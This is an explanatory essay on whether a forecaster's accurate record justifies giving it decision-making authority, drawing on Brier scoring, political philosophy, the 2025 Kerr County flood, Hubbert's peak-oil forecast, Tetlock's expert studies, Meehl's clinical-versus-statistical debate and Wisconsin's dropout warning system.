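# When accurate forecasting lends a system illegitimate authority

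## What does it mean to give a forecaster authority?

A forecast is a statement, usually with a probability attached, about something that nobody has yet observed. Weather services, central banks, epidemiologists and climate modellers routinely publish forecasts, and AI systems increasingly do too. When a forecaster has often been right, people tend to give it a say in what should be done as well. Whether they should, and how large that say should be, is an old problem in political philosophy that also involves a good deal of statistics. The philosopher Carissa Véliz's book *Prophecy* (April 2026) treats forecasts, from ancient oracles to present-day algorithms, as instruments of authority that help to shape the future, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *New book by Dr Carissa Véliz explores the power of prediction*.

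Suppose a city's flood forecaster has told the council every evening for ten years how likely the river is to flood the next day, and the forecasts have been accurate. A councillor now proposes that the forecasts should settle two matters the council has always argued over: which residents must leave when the water rises, and where developers may build.

### What "right for ten years" means

A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of a flood is not wrong if there is no flood, so a single forecast proves very little. The council has to look at the forecaster's track record, which is the scored history of all their past forecasts. There are two common ways to score forecasts.

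One is calibration, the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A forecaster is well calibrated if floods follow about 70% of the evenings on which it gives a 70% chance, about 40% of those on which it gives 40%, and about 10% of those on which it gives 10%.

The other is the Brier score, which takes its name from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% for a flood that comes scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the flood stays away, the same forecast scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The forecaster's overall score is the average across all forecasts, and lower is better: 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who says 50% every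 time gets 0.25. (Brier's original formula added up the gaps for "flood" and "no flood" separately, which doubles every figure.)

Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to hedge or play the system. Squaring the errors achieves this because a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she thinks the chance of an event is 70%. If she says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100% to sound decisive, her expected score is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse.

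Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful, as Brier also pointed out. If the river floods on one day in a hundred, a forecaster who says 1% every evening has perfect calibration and a Brier score of about 0.01, but never warns anyone of a flood. A fair test therefore compares the forecaster with a rival who knows only the long-run average. Brier's example used ten rain forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. On his scale, which doubles the score used in the flood example, the forecasts scored 0.19, while saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42. We will assume that the city's forecaster has beaten the long-run average by a similar margin for a decade.

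### Being believed and being obeyed

Residents who pack a bag because the forecaster has given 80% are treating it as an epistemic (or theoretical) authority, a source whose word gives others good reason to believe something. The standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), is a doctor's diagnosis. A practical authority gives people reasons to act and, on the usual view, can impose new duties on them. A government that sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour gives drivers a duty to obey it, even if they think 60 would have been better.

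An order differs from very good advice most clearly in how it affects a person's own deliberation. *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise* (Peter, 2019) describes as standard a definition by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, on which a legitimate authority gives "pre-emptive" reasons, which replace the reasons people would otherwise weigh. A family that hears "80%" weighs it alongside their other concerns, such as the grandmother who travels badly and the shop they would have to leave unguarded. An evacuation order is meant to replace that weighing, at least within the limits of what the authority may order. The forecaster's record so far consists of forecasts the family could weigh for themselves, but the councillor wants the forecaster to issue orders.

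People may obey a body that has no right to their obedience. Legitimacy, in the sense that matters most here, is the right to exercise power. The sociologist Max Weber used the word for people's belief that those in power ought to hold it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes his descriptive sense from the normative one. "Perceived legitimacy" is a clearer name for Weber's sense. A body can have either kind without the other. Residents might follow the forecaster's instructions for years simply because the floods kept arriving as predicted, although no law or vote had put it in charge. They might also ignore a lawful order from a council they despise. A long run of correct forecasts tends to win people's belief, which is a reason to be careful about treating their acceptance as proof of a right.

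Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, divides the justification of power into three questions: what power is used for, how it is used, and who holds it. Lazar uses "legitimacy" only for the "how" question and "authority" only for the "who" question, which is narrower than the usage above. The forecaster's record on floods is relevant to the first question, since better forecasts should help the city use its power well. It has much less to do with whether residents can appeal against an order, or with who gave the forecaster the job.

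### From being heard to deciding

Authority also comes in degrees. A forecaster's standing is the weight its output has in a collective decision, whether by rule or by habit. Decision-makers may simply consider the forecast, or they may have to respond to it. The forecast may also trigger an action agreed beforehand, block a decision, or determine it. Flood management has examples of most of these.

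The US National Weather Service mostly issues forecasts and warnings, and others decide how to act. After the July 2025 flood on the Guadalupe River in Texas, the state's lieutenant governor said that the message had gone out to local leaders the day before, and that evacuation was "up to the local counties and mayors under the law" (KSAT, *Flood timeline*, 2025). According to the US Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026), forecasters issued a flood watch at 1:18 p.m. on July 3 and a flash flood warning at 1:14 a.m. on July 4, an estimated 106 minutes before the river reached flood stage at the town of Hunt. They began telephoning the county at about 3:38 a.m. They reached the sheriff's office at 4:32 and the emergency coordinator at 6:19, after the river at Hunt had crested at more than 37 feet. The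 flood killed 117 people in Kerr County.

That night is the best argument for giving forecasters more than an advisory role. Scientific American's *Texas Flood Forecasts Were Accurate but Not Sufficient to Save Lives* (2025) summarizes the reason in its title. But an automatic evacuation tied to the flash flood warning would have started late in Kerrville, some nine miles downstream of Hunt. The warning there came only about 26 minutes ahead of the water, against the 65 minutes that the service aims for. The service also issues more than 4,000 flash flood warnings a year, and the public would soon lose patience with a rule that evacuated riverside homes at every warning.

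In England, the flood forecaster is the Environment Agency, the public body responsible for flood risk. Planning authorities must consult it before they decide on many kinds of building in flood zones, but they can go against its advice. The Environment Agency's *How to use the list of planning objections* counts 301 homes that won permission against its flood advice in the year to March 2025. A council may have good reason to approve houses even when the flood forecast is correct. MHCLG's *Response to claims on housebuilding and flooding* (2026), from the British housing ministry, defends some development in areas at risk on the ground that there are no alternative sites.

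Yet in the same year councils decided over 96% of the applications in line with the agency's advice. The figure comes from a sample and can't show how many of those applications the councils would have refused anyway. Even so, a body with no power to decide nearly always gets the decision it advises, so the formal rules are a poor guide to how much standing a forecaster has in practice. The rules have also gone further than consultation. Under a direction that the UK government (2006) planned alongside new flood guidance, a council that wanted to approve a major development over the agency's sustained objection had to first notify the Secretary of State, who might stop it.

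The Maeslant Barrier, a pair of gates each 210 metres wide that protects the Rotterdam area from the sea, shows how a forecast can trigger an action agreed beforehand. According to *Maeslant Barrier*, by Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs it, the gates close automatically when the predicted water level passes three metres above the Dutch reference level near Rotterdam, or 2.9 metres near Dordrecht. A team watches and can step in. Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman report in *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw* that a storm first triggered the mechanism on 21 December 2023, after 26 years of service, and that every earlier closure was a test or was started by the operator. The forecast has great power on such a night, but only over the factual question of whether the water will pass a threshold, because whoever chose the thresholds had already decided when the gates should close.

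A forecast triggers an action only if the action is required. Kerr County's disaster plan linked steps to the Weather Service's alerts. The Texas Tribune's *Kerr County officials failed to follow certain aspects of disaster plan* (2025) quotes the plan as saying that after a flood watch, "readiness actions may include" closer monitoring and warning signs. Because the plan said "may", it gave forecasters no more authority than they had before, and they still depended on others choosing to act on their alerts.

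A forecaster with a veto can stop a plan but can't put another in its place. The city's forecaster might be able to rule out houses on the water meadow and leave the council to choose among the remaining sites. English rules come close to this for the functional floodplain, the land in Flood Zone 3b. Under the *National flood risk standing advice for local planning authorities*, councils should not permit any development there in the "highly", "more" or "less vulnerable" classes, so the zone's boundary strongly affects which sites they can approve. Councils find that boundary in their strategic flood risk assessments, which planning authorities prepare themselves.

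At the top of the scale, the forecaster decides without needing anyone else's agreement. In the city, it would set the threshold for evacuation, deciding whether a 20% chance of flooding is enough to empty a hospital or whether the patients should stay until the chance is 60%. When the councillor says that the forecasts should "settle" who leaves, that could mean giving the forecaster this authority, or it could mean starting an evacuation automatically at a threshold the council has picked. The council ought to ask which before it votes.

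### The argument in four steps

The councillor argues directly from the forecasting record to the right to decide. That argument has four steps, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

1. *The forecaster has been accurate in the past, so it is reliable on this question.* A record from ordinary years may not carry over to an extreme one: for weeks before the Red River flood of 1997 the National Weather Service predicted a peak of 49 feet at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the river reached 54, according to MPR News' *Flood forecasting improves after 1997 disaster* (2007).
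2. *It is reliable about what will happen, so it knows what each option would cause.* Someone can know that a district will probably flood without knowing how many people would come to harm on the road out of it, and a forecast that people act on may change the very thing it predicts.
3. *It knows the consequences, so it knows which option is best.* Two councillors can accept every one of the forecaster's probabilities and still disagree about how much risk to life the city should run for the sake of more housing.
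4. *It knows best, so it may decide.* "You may be correct, but what makes you boss?" asks the political philosopher David Estlund, whom Peter quotes.

How many of the four steps a proposal needs depends on how much authority it would give the forecaster. If the forecaster's view will only be heard, the proposal needs little more than the first step. The same is true of the forecast that closes the Maeslant Barrier, because engineers designed the gates to hold back a surge and somebody else set the level at which they shut. If the forecaster will make the decision, the proposal needs all four steps, although the forecaster's record doesn't have to supply every one. A hydraulic engineer might work out what each option would do, the residents might vote on their priorities, and a law might grant the power. The councillor would then have a much better case, with the ten good years as only one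 part of it.

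## What does a record of accurate forecasts prove?

The councillor's first step is to infer from a good record that a forecaster is reliable on the question at hand. In 1956 the American geologist M. King Hubbert forecast that US oil production would peak between 1965 and 1970, and it peaked in 1970. He and many others made the same inference, taking his success as proof of a general theory about how oil runs out, but the theory later failed in the United States.

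### Hubbert's forecast

Hubbert had strong views on who should govern long before he forecast anything. Ingebritsen and Manga (2023) report in *M. King Hubbert*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, that he and Howard Scott founded Technocracy Incorporated in 1932. Technocracy is government in which technical experts make or effectively settle public decisions. Hubbert's version was extreme. His *Technocracy Study Course* of 1934 proposed that people chosen for their technical qualifications should run all the physical equipment of North America under a single "Continental Director". Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, quotes him dismissing "all philosophic concepts of human equality, democracy and political economy". Ingebritsen and Manga report that his interest in technocracy had declined by the end of the 1930s. Deming, a severe critic,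 says he remained a technocrat to the end of his life and blames ideology for his mistakes about oil. The claim about ideology is hard to test, and the forecast can be judged without it.

Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, built a simple argument on two facts about any finite resource: production begins at zero and must eventually return to zero, and total production can't exceed the amount available to extract. He put the total for US crude oil at 150 billion barrels, of which the country had already produced 52.5 billion. Output was still rising, so he found almost no way to draw the rest of the production curve without a peak at about 1965. He then tried 200 billion barrels, in case the first figure was too low. The peak moved only to about 1970, since much of the extra oil would be produced during the decline.

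Hubbert's famous date for the peak comes from his second curve, which assumed an additional 50 billion barrels that AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest* describes as arbitrary. Still, most people at the time did not believe a peak would come so early, and he got the timing right.

Hubbert did worse on volume. His higher curve peaked at 3 billion barrels a year, while the United States produced 3.5 billion in 1970, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*. The gap widened during the decline. By 2000 output was 2.3 times what his symmetrical curve implied, as Vaclav Smil points out in IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalyptic Thinking* (2020). Production fell to a low of 1.8 billion barrels in 2008 and then rose, passing the 1970 peak in 2018 at 4.0 billion and reaching 4.5 billion in 2019. By the end of 2021 the country had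 produced 239 billion barrels, well over the 200 billion that Hubbert had treated as a generous estimate of the total it would ever produce.

He was also wrong about the shape of the curve, and he had less excuse for this error because he had written in his own paper that production passes through "one or several maxima" on its way back to zero. He gave the example of Illinois, where oil output peaked early in the century, declined for about 25 years, and then climbed to a much higher second peak in 1940, after prospectors began to use the seismograph. Horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing (pumping fluid into rock at high pressure to crack it) later led to a similar second peak for the whole country.

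Hubbert's defenders can reasonably reply that his reserve figures covered only oil that the methods of the 1950s could extract, so new technology made his forecast outdated without refuting it. Ingebritsen and Manga judge his curves "quite good" from 1956 to 2006, though that seems generous given Smil's figure for 2000. They attribute the later rise in production to oil from dense rock that nobody could profitably tap before. Hubbert himself had helped explain the physics of hydraulic fracturing.

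This clears Hubbert of incompetence, but it doesn't help anyone who used the forecast to decide energy policy. A government worried about shortages needs to know how much oil there will be, including any produced by new methods. Hubbert did consider better recovery techniques, but he expected them mainly to slow the decline.

### The oracle and the Geological Survey

Hubbert joined the US Geological Survey in 1964 and soon clashed with Vincent McKelvey, who became its director in 1971. Under McKelvey, the Survey estimated the country's oil at up to 590 billion barrels, about three times Hubbert's figure, according to *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy*. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* quotes a 1962 letter in which McKelvey called even 590 billion conservative.

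US oil production peaked in 1970, and three years later the Arab oil embargo left drivers queuing for petrol. Admirers called Hubbert a "prophet" and an "oracle". In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter told Americans that their oil and gas were "simply running out". The columnist Anthony Lewis wrote in *The New York Times* that it was very new for the government to base its policy on Hubbert's thesis. Officials also used the forecasts to refuse subsidies to exploration companies, arguing that the companies would be looking for oil that didn't exist. McKelvey resigned under pressure at the start of 1978. Deming presents this as the politicization of a scientific agency. Ingebritsen and Manga add that the Survey's estimates looked grossly optimistic by then.

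Deming's conclusion that Hubbert was wrong and his critics right is only half true. The 239 billion barrels produced by 2021 are more than Hubbert allowed for but far short of 590 billion, and nobody yet knows the final total. The best estimate so far may be the 300 billion barrels that Richard Gonzalez, whom hardly anyone remembers, called reasonable and possibly too low in 1957.

Hubbert also applied the same method to US natural gas and world oil. He later forecast that US gas production would peak in 1975, and the country has since produced more gas than he predicted it ever would. In 1956 he put the world oil peak at about 2000, and he later moved it to about 1995, but world production was 21.7 billion barrels in 1977 and 34 billion in 2018. He was wrong about the timing of the world peak, though timing was the one thing he had got right for American oil. His followers did no better.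 The geologist Kenneth Deffeyes, for example, set the global peak on Thanksgiving Day 2005.

The public thus treated one success, on one resource in one country, as a record. Hubbert gave no probabilities, so nobody could have calculated a Brier score for him. Smil notes that people had been predicting the end of oil for about a century, and when enough people make predictions, some will come true by chance.

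### How luck produces a perfect record

Suppose 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses. Each person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing all ten correctly, so on average one person will have a perfect record. Another ten, on average, will make only one mistake. If the person with the perfect record guesses another ten tosses, the best estimate is that five will be right.

Calling ten coin tosses correctly would be startling from someone chosen in advance, but it means very little from someone picked out afterwards for that score, unless there is some reason to think that a few of the guessers have real ability. Suppose that one of 1,024 guessers can foresee coin tosses with 90% accuracy. Her chance of getting all ten right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, while the other 1,023 will produce one perfect score between them on average. A person with a perfect score is therefore nearly three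 times as likely to be lucky as gifted. With twenty tosses, her chance of a perfect score falls to 12%, but the chance that any of the others gets one falls to about one in a thousand, so a perfect scorer is the gifted one with over 99% probability.

Among real forecasters, a spectacular success may even be a sign of bad judgment. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, derive this from a formal model and find the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. Extreme outcomes are rare, so someone who weighs all the evidence will seldom predict one, while someone who overreacts to a single striking signal will predict them often and occasionally be right. People who overreact will therefore be overrepresented among those who correctly predicted an extreme event.

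Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that the analyst who correctly called the most extreme events in the *Journal*'s survey also had the worst overall accuracy. He called six such events, but his forecasts missed the outcome by 41.5%, against an average of 17.4% for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, was one of the few to foresee a burst of inflation. He credited a visit to a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous rounds, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

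Denrell says that successful bold predictions are no evidence of competence. That seems too strong, since a good forecaster will also make an extreme forecast when there is good evidence for it. But nobody can tell a good forecaster from a poor one without seeing their failures as well as their successes, and the public rarely sees the failures.

The city council could make the same mistake by reviewing its flood forecasts only after floods. Suppose ten out of 1,000 evenings are followed by a flood. A careful forecaster says 40% on 25 evenings, including those ten, and 0% on the rest. An alarmist says 90% every evening. If the council scores only the ten evenings before floods, the alarmist's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.01 and the careful forecaster's is 0.36, which makes the alarmist seem far better. Over all 1,000 evenings, the careful forecaster does far better, scoring 0.006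 to the alarmist's 0.80.

Judging forecasts only on extreme events can discredit even the most skilful forecaster, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma (*Forecaster's Dilemma*, 2015). *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that this practice rewards people for exaggerating. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds the same practice in specialists' recent comparisons of weather models.

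### Tetlock's experts

The remedy is to decide in advance who will forecast what, and then count every forecast. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this for nearly twenty years with 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On a typical question, the expert divided the probability among three outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength. Tetlock scored the project's 82,361 probability estimates for calibration and for discrimination, meaning how far the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't.

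Collins's *Expert Political judgment* reports that the experts barely did better than someone who gave each of three outcomes a one-third probability, though they did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Neither years of experience nor working within their own field made much difference. A Medley of Potpourri's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly so happened, and more than a quarter of their "sure things" did not.

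Style of thinking mattered more. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many small things and distrust grand theories. Foxes scored better on both measures. When events surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, while hedgehogs revised theirs by 19%. Hubbert's reliance on a single bell-shaped curve looks very much like hedgehog thinking.

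In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) write that experts struggled to outdo forecasters from other fields, and to beat simple extrapolation from past rates on matters such as changes of leader. They deny that the study showed experts doing no better than monkeys throwing darts, which is what the Journal of Accountancy told its readers. The findings still count against trusting forecasters for their credentials, and in favor of using past rates.

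### The case for trusting formulas

The best evidence that a record deserves trust comes from comparisons between experts and very simple formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a trained clinician or a rule based on how often each outcome occurred in similar cases predicts people's behaviour more accurately when both have the same information. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews Meehl's argument and the research since.

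The earliest study Meehl found dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner who came up for parole in Illinois, such as age, type of offence and whether he had ever held a job. He scored each fact 0 or 1 and added them up. Of 68 men with 16 or more favourable facts, one offended again. Of 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess then compared his method with two prison psychiatrists on a set of 1,000 men:

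| | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's sum | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the sum gave a prediction for every man.

Later, larger reviews found the same thing. In 2000 Grove and colleagues gathered 136 comparisons. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 46%, by about five percentage points or more. Formulas and clinicians were roughly level in 48%, and clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%. In 2006 Ægisdóttir and colleagues looked at 48 comparisons, of which 52% favoured the statistical method and 10% the clinician.

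Recht accepts all this but thinks that the contest was rigged, because whoever decides to score predictions by their average has already settled which method will win. He calls this "metrical determinism". To see how it works, put together all the prisoners whose recorded facts are identical, and suppose that a fraction *q* of them reoffend. If a forecaster gives every man in the group the probability *p*, the group's average Brier score is

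*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the term before it is zero when *p* equals *q*. So the best possible forecast is the group's rate of reoffending, which is a statistic. Under other scoring rules the best forecast may be a different number, but it still depends only on that rate.

Recht's proof doesn't make Meehl's result empty. Suppose 100 men have identical records and 30 of them will reoffend. A formula that forecasts 30% for each man scores 0.21, where lower is better. A psychiatrist follows her hunches and forecasts 10% for half the men and 50% for the other half. If her hunches are worthless, she scores 0.25 and does worse than the formula. But if 10% of the first half and 50% of the second half do reoffend, she scores 0.17 and beats it. Algebra can't determine which case is true, and Recht's proof excludes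 the second by requiring the same forecast for everyone with the same recorded facts.

Meehl knew about such cases. He gave the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg, which a clinician would notice but a table would not include. He proposed counting how often clinicians are right when they call a case special. The studies come close to such a count, and they suggest that clinicians rarely spot enough real exceptions to make up for their false hunches. The algebra also assumes that next year's prisoners will behave like last year's, and only experience can show whether they do. Recht has explained why formulas are hard to beat, but his explanation doesn't guarantee that they will win.

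Recht's argument is more convincing about scope. Meehl's finding covers questions with a short list of possible answers, machine-readable data, and a population that stays much the same. Recht also objects that the person affected by a decision cares about their own case, not the average. This objection is less persuasive, because a prisoner who can't tell which way an error would go still has reason to want the method that makes fewer errors. The prisoner has a better complaint if the score treats two kinds of error as equal and he doesn't.

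Hubbert's question was outside that scope altogether. Burgess had 1,000 parole cases, and the United States has had only one history of oil production.

### When a record carries over to a new question

How many scored forecasts are enough depends on what they are about. Twenty tosses were plenty to identify a person who is right 90% of the time, but a forecaster with a slight edge would need far more. For forecasts of quantities, such as barrels of oil, even a long record may mislead. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts make enormous errors so often that their average error may never stabilize, because the next error can be larger than all the earlier ones combined.

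When a forecaster's record is used to judge how far to trust a new forecast, the similarity of the past questions to the new one matters as much as their number, and the limits of a forecaster's skill can be surprising. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked some of his experts for forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, which he and his colleagues scored in 2022. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. The samples were small, but anyone who had inferred skill on borders from skill on weapons would have been wrong.

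Accuracy in that study also fell as the horizon lengthened, and confidence doesn't always fall with it. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) reports that the economist Marco Del Negro examined four decades of professional forecasts of US growth and inflation and found that forecasters became more overconfident the further ahead they looked. The difficulty with long horizons affects even the best records available. "Superforecasters", people with a proven record of beating most others in forecasting tournaments, made their name in a US government contest between 2011 and 2015. The contest's questions mostly looked between a month and a year ahead, and the organizers chose them so that a sensible answer would lie between 10% and 90%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. A high score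 in that contest is therefore only weak evidence that someone can judge a 1% risk over thirty years.

Finally, the world has to keep working as it did while the forecaster built up the record. Recht points out that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because they lose accuracy over time, while some medical risk scores stay in use for decades after they have stopped working well. Hubbert's curve stopped being accurate when drillers learned to get oil out of shale.

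The city's flood forecaster does well on most of these points when predicting whether the river will flood tomorrow. It has made a forecast every evening for ten years, about 3,650 in total, all for the same river and one day ahead. But the river floods on only one day in a hundred, so about 36 of those forecasts came before a flood, and perhaps none came before a very severe one, when evacuation matters most. The councillor's other proposal, using the forecasts to decide where developers may build, requires predicting floods over the lifetime of a house. The forecaster has no record on that question because it has never made such a forecast.

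## Does predicting what will happen show what would happen if we acted?

Suppose a forecaster has a long, fully scored record on exactly the right question. The councillor's second step is to infer that it can also predict the effects of each option. A hypothetical election shows how a forecaster can be as accurate as possible and still be no guide to those effects.

### A perfect forecast and a false conclusion

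A country is about to vote. Official figures arrive late, so the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the economy is already bad. Voters can feel it in their wages, and they punish the government: the opposition wins with probability 0.8 if the economy is bad and 0.2 if it is good. Afterwards a bad economy stays bad with probability 0.7 and a good one turns bad with probability 0.2, whoever wins. In 1,000 such elections, the average result would be:

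| | Opposition wins | Government wins |
|---|---|---|
| Economy bad on election day | 400 | 100 |
| Economy good on election day | 100 | 400 |
| Economy bad a year later | 280 + 20 = 300 | 70 + 80 = 150 |
| Chance of a bad economy a year later | 60% | 30% |

A perfectly calibrated forecaster therefore gives a 60% chance of a bad economy after an opposition win and a 30% chance after a government win. The chances differ because an opposition win is evidence that the economy was bad when people voted. The winner has no effect on the economy, so a newspaper would be wrong to report that the opposition would double the risk.

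The 60% and 30% are conditional forecasts, which statisticians write as P(Y | X), the chance of Y given that we observe X. A voter needs the causal effect, the difference that choosing one party makes to the outcome. If a coin toss decided who governs, the opposition would take over in good times as often as in bad, and the chance of a bad economy a year later would be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 45%. It would also be 45% under the government. The notation for these chances is P(Y | do(X)), the chance of Y if somebody brings X about.

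Scoring the forecasts won't expose the mistake. The forecaster who says 60% and 30% gets an average Brier score of 0.225. A rival who says 45% in both cases gets a worse score, 0.2475, despite having answered the voter's question correctly.

The error can also reverse the ranking of the options. Suppose the opposition is better at running the economy, and its victory cuts the chance of a bad economy by ten percentage points from either starting position. The correct conditional forecasts of a bad economy are now 50% after an opposition win and 30% after a government win, so a voter who relied on them would reject the party that would help the economy.

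More data of the same kind would only make the 60% and 30% more precise. *Everything Is Prediction* treats prediction as the basic object in machine learning, but says that "no predictive accuracy bridges the gap" here without further assumptions about causes. Economists have a related warning, the Lucas critique, that patterns in past data may not hold after a change of policy.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of returning to hospital. The pattern was real, because doctors were more likely to put those patients in intensive care, where they received better treatment. If a hospital had given them ordinary care because their risk was low, it would have taken away the treatment that kept it low.

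### Umbrellas and rain dances

Some decisions don't require causal knowledge of this kind. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work needs only a good forecast, since carrying the umbrella has no effect on the weather. Someone who faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

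They put the difference into a formula. Let π be the payoff, *X* the action and *Y* the outcome, here rain. The gain from a little more of the action is

dπ/d*X* = ∂π/∂*X* + (∂π/∂*Y*) × (∂*Y*/∂*X*).

The term ∂π/∂*X* is the value of the action at a given level of rain. An umbrella is worth a lot in a downpour and nothing in sunshine, so estimating this term requires predicting the rain. The term ∂*Y*/∂*X* is the effect of the action on the rain. It is zero for umbrellas, so the decision to carry one depends only on prediction. A rain dance is worthless unless it brings rain, so ∂π/∂*X* is zero and the decision to dance depends only on the causal effect.

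The kind of decision depends on whether the action would change the chance of the forecast event, and on whether we already know how much good the action does if the event happens and if it doesn't. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that this payoff is known, which is easy to accept for umbrellas but much harder for most public policy.

A family that packs a bag when the forecast gives an 80% chance of flooding has an umbrella problem, because the bag doesn't affect the river and the family knows how it would help in a flood. An evacuation doesn't affect the river either, but its value also depends on the dangers of the road, which river forecasts don't cover. Building houses on the water meadow may change the flood itself, since walls and raised ground can push water elsewhere.

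Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement. The operation costs about $15,000 and takes months to recover from, so a patient who will soon die gains little from it. The researchers trained a model on insurance claims from older Americans and tested it on 32,695 patients. About 4% of all patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, but among the tenth the model rated riskiest, 24% did. The researchers left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them. They also checked whether the riskiest patients had more to gain from surgery, and found that signs of severe joint trouble, such as visits to the doctor for pain, did not vary much with risk. The case for using the forecast depends on both of these steps, which concern cause and effect.

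Wang and colleagues reply that few real problems resemble the umbrella. They studied machine-learning systems that predict something about a person and then decide how to treat that person, and they report that all of them required causal knowledge. For example, two students may be equally likely to leave school, one because she is failing and the other because her family is moving to another city. Tutoring could help only the first. The claim is more plausible for schools, courts and lenders, which usually act to change what a person does next, than for decisions in general, where it would be far too strong. People often need only a forecast to decide what to pack or whether to carry an umbrella.

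### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Kleinberg and colleagues' list of prediction problems includes finding the young people at highest risk so that somebody can help them. Wisconsin has done this since 2012. Its Dropout Early Warning System uses more than 40 facts about each pupil, from test scores to family income, to estimate the pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It then labels each pupil low, moderate or high risk. The state recommends that schools attend to the high-risk group first, but doesn't require it.

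*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined the predictions for about 215,000 pupils in their last year before high school. The system ranked pupils well by their chance of graduating on time. Nearly 97% of the low-risk pupils did so, against 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. For a randomly chosen pair of pupils, one who graduated on time and one who didn't, the system gave the on-time graduate the better score about 80% of the time.

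The system's probabilities consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating, and the error was larger for some groups. White pupils with a score of about 35% graduated about 80% of the time, as did non-white pupils with a score of about 60%. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have reached these white pupils before the non-white pupils, although both groups needed help equally.

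To test whether the warnings helped, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff. Comparing all high-risk pupils with the rest wouldn't have shown this, because the high-risk pupils were more likely to drop out to begin with. For nearly every pupil, the system added about three percentage points to the predicted chance of graduating and applied the high-risk label if the total was below 78.5%. A pupil with a predicted chance of 75.4% was labelled high risk, and one with 75.6% was labelled moderate risk. Two such pupils are practically alike apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff would be an effect of the label and whatever help came with it.

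Among 1,888 pupils close to that cutoff, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. At the cutoff between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. A five-point gain would be large, about the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The data are compatible with a gain of that size and with no gain.

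The study therefore doesn't show that the warnings failed. It also covers only pupils near the cutoffs, so it doesn't show how the label affected those at greatest risk. Still, after almost a decade and some 215,000 predictions, the state could identify quite accurately which pupils were likely to drop out but didn't know whether telling schools about them kept anyone in class. Perdomo and colleagues describe an earlier trial that randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to use a warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence but no improvement on the other measures.

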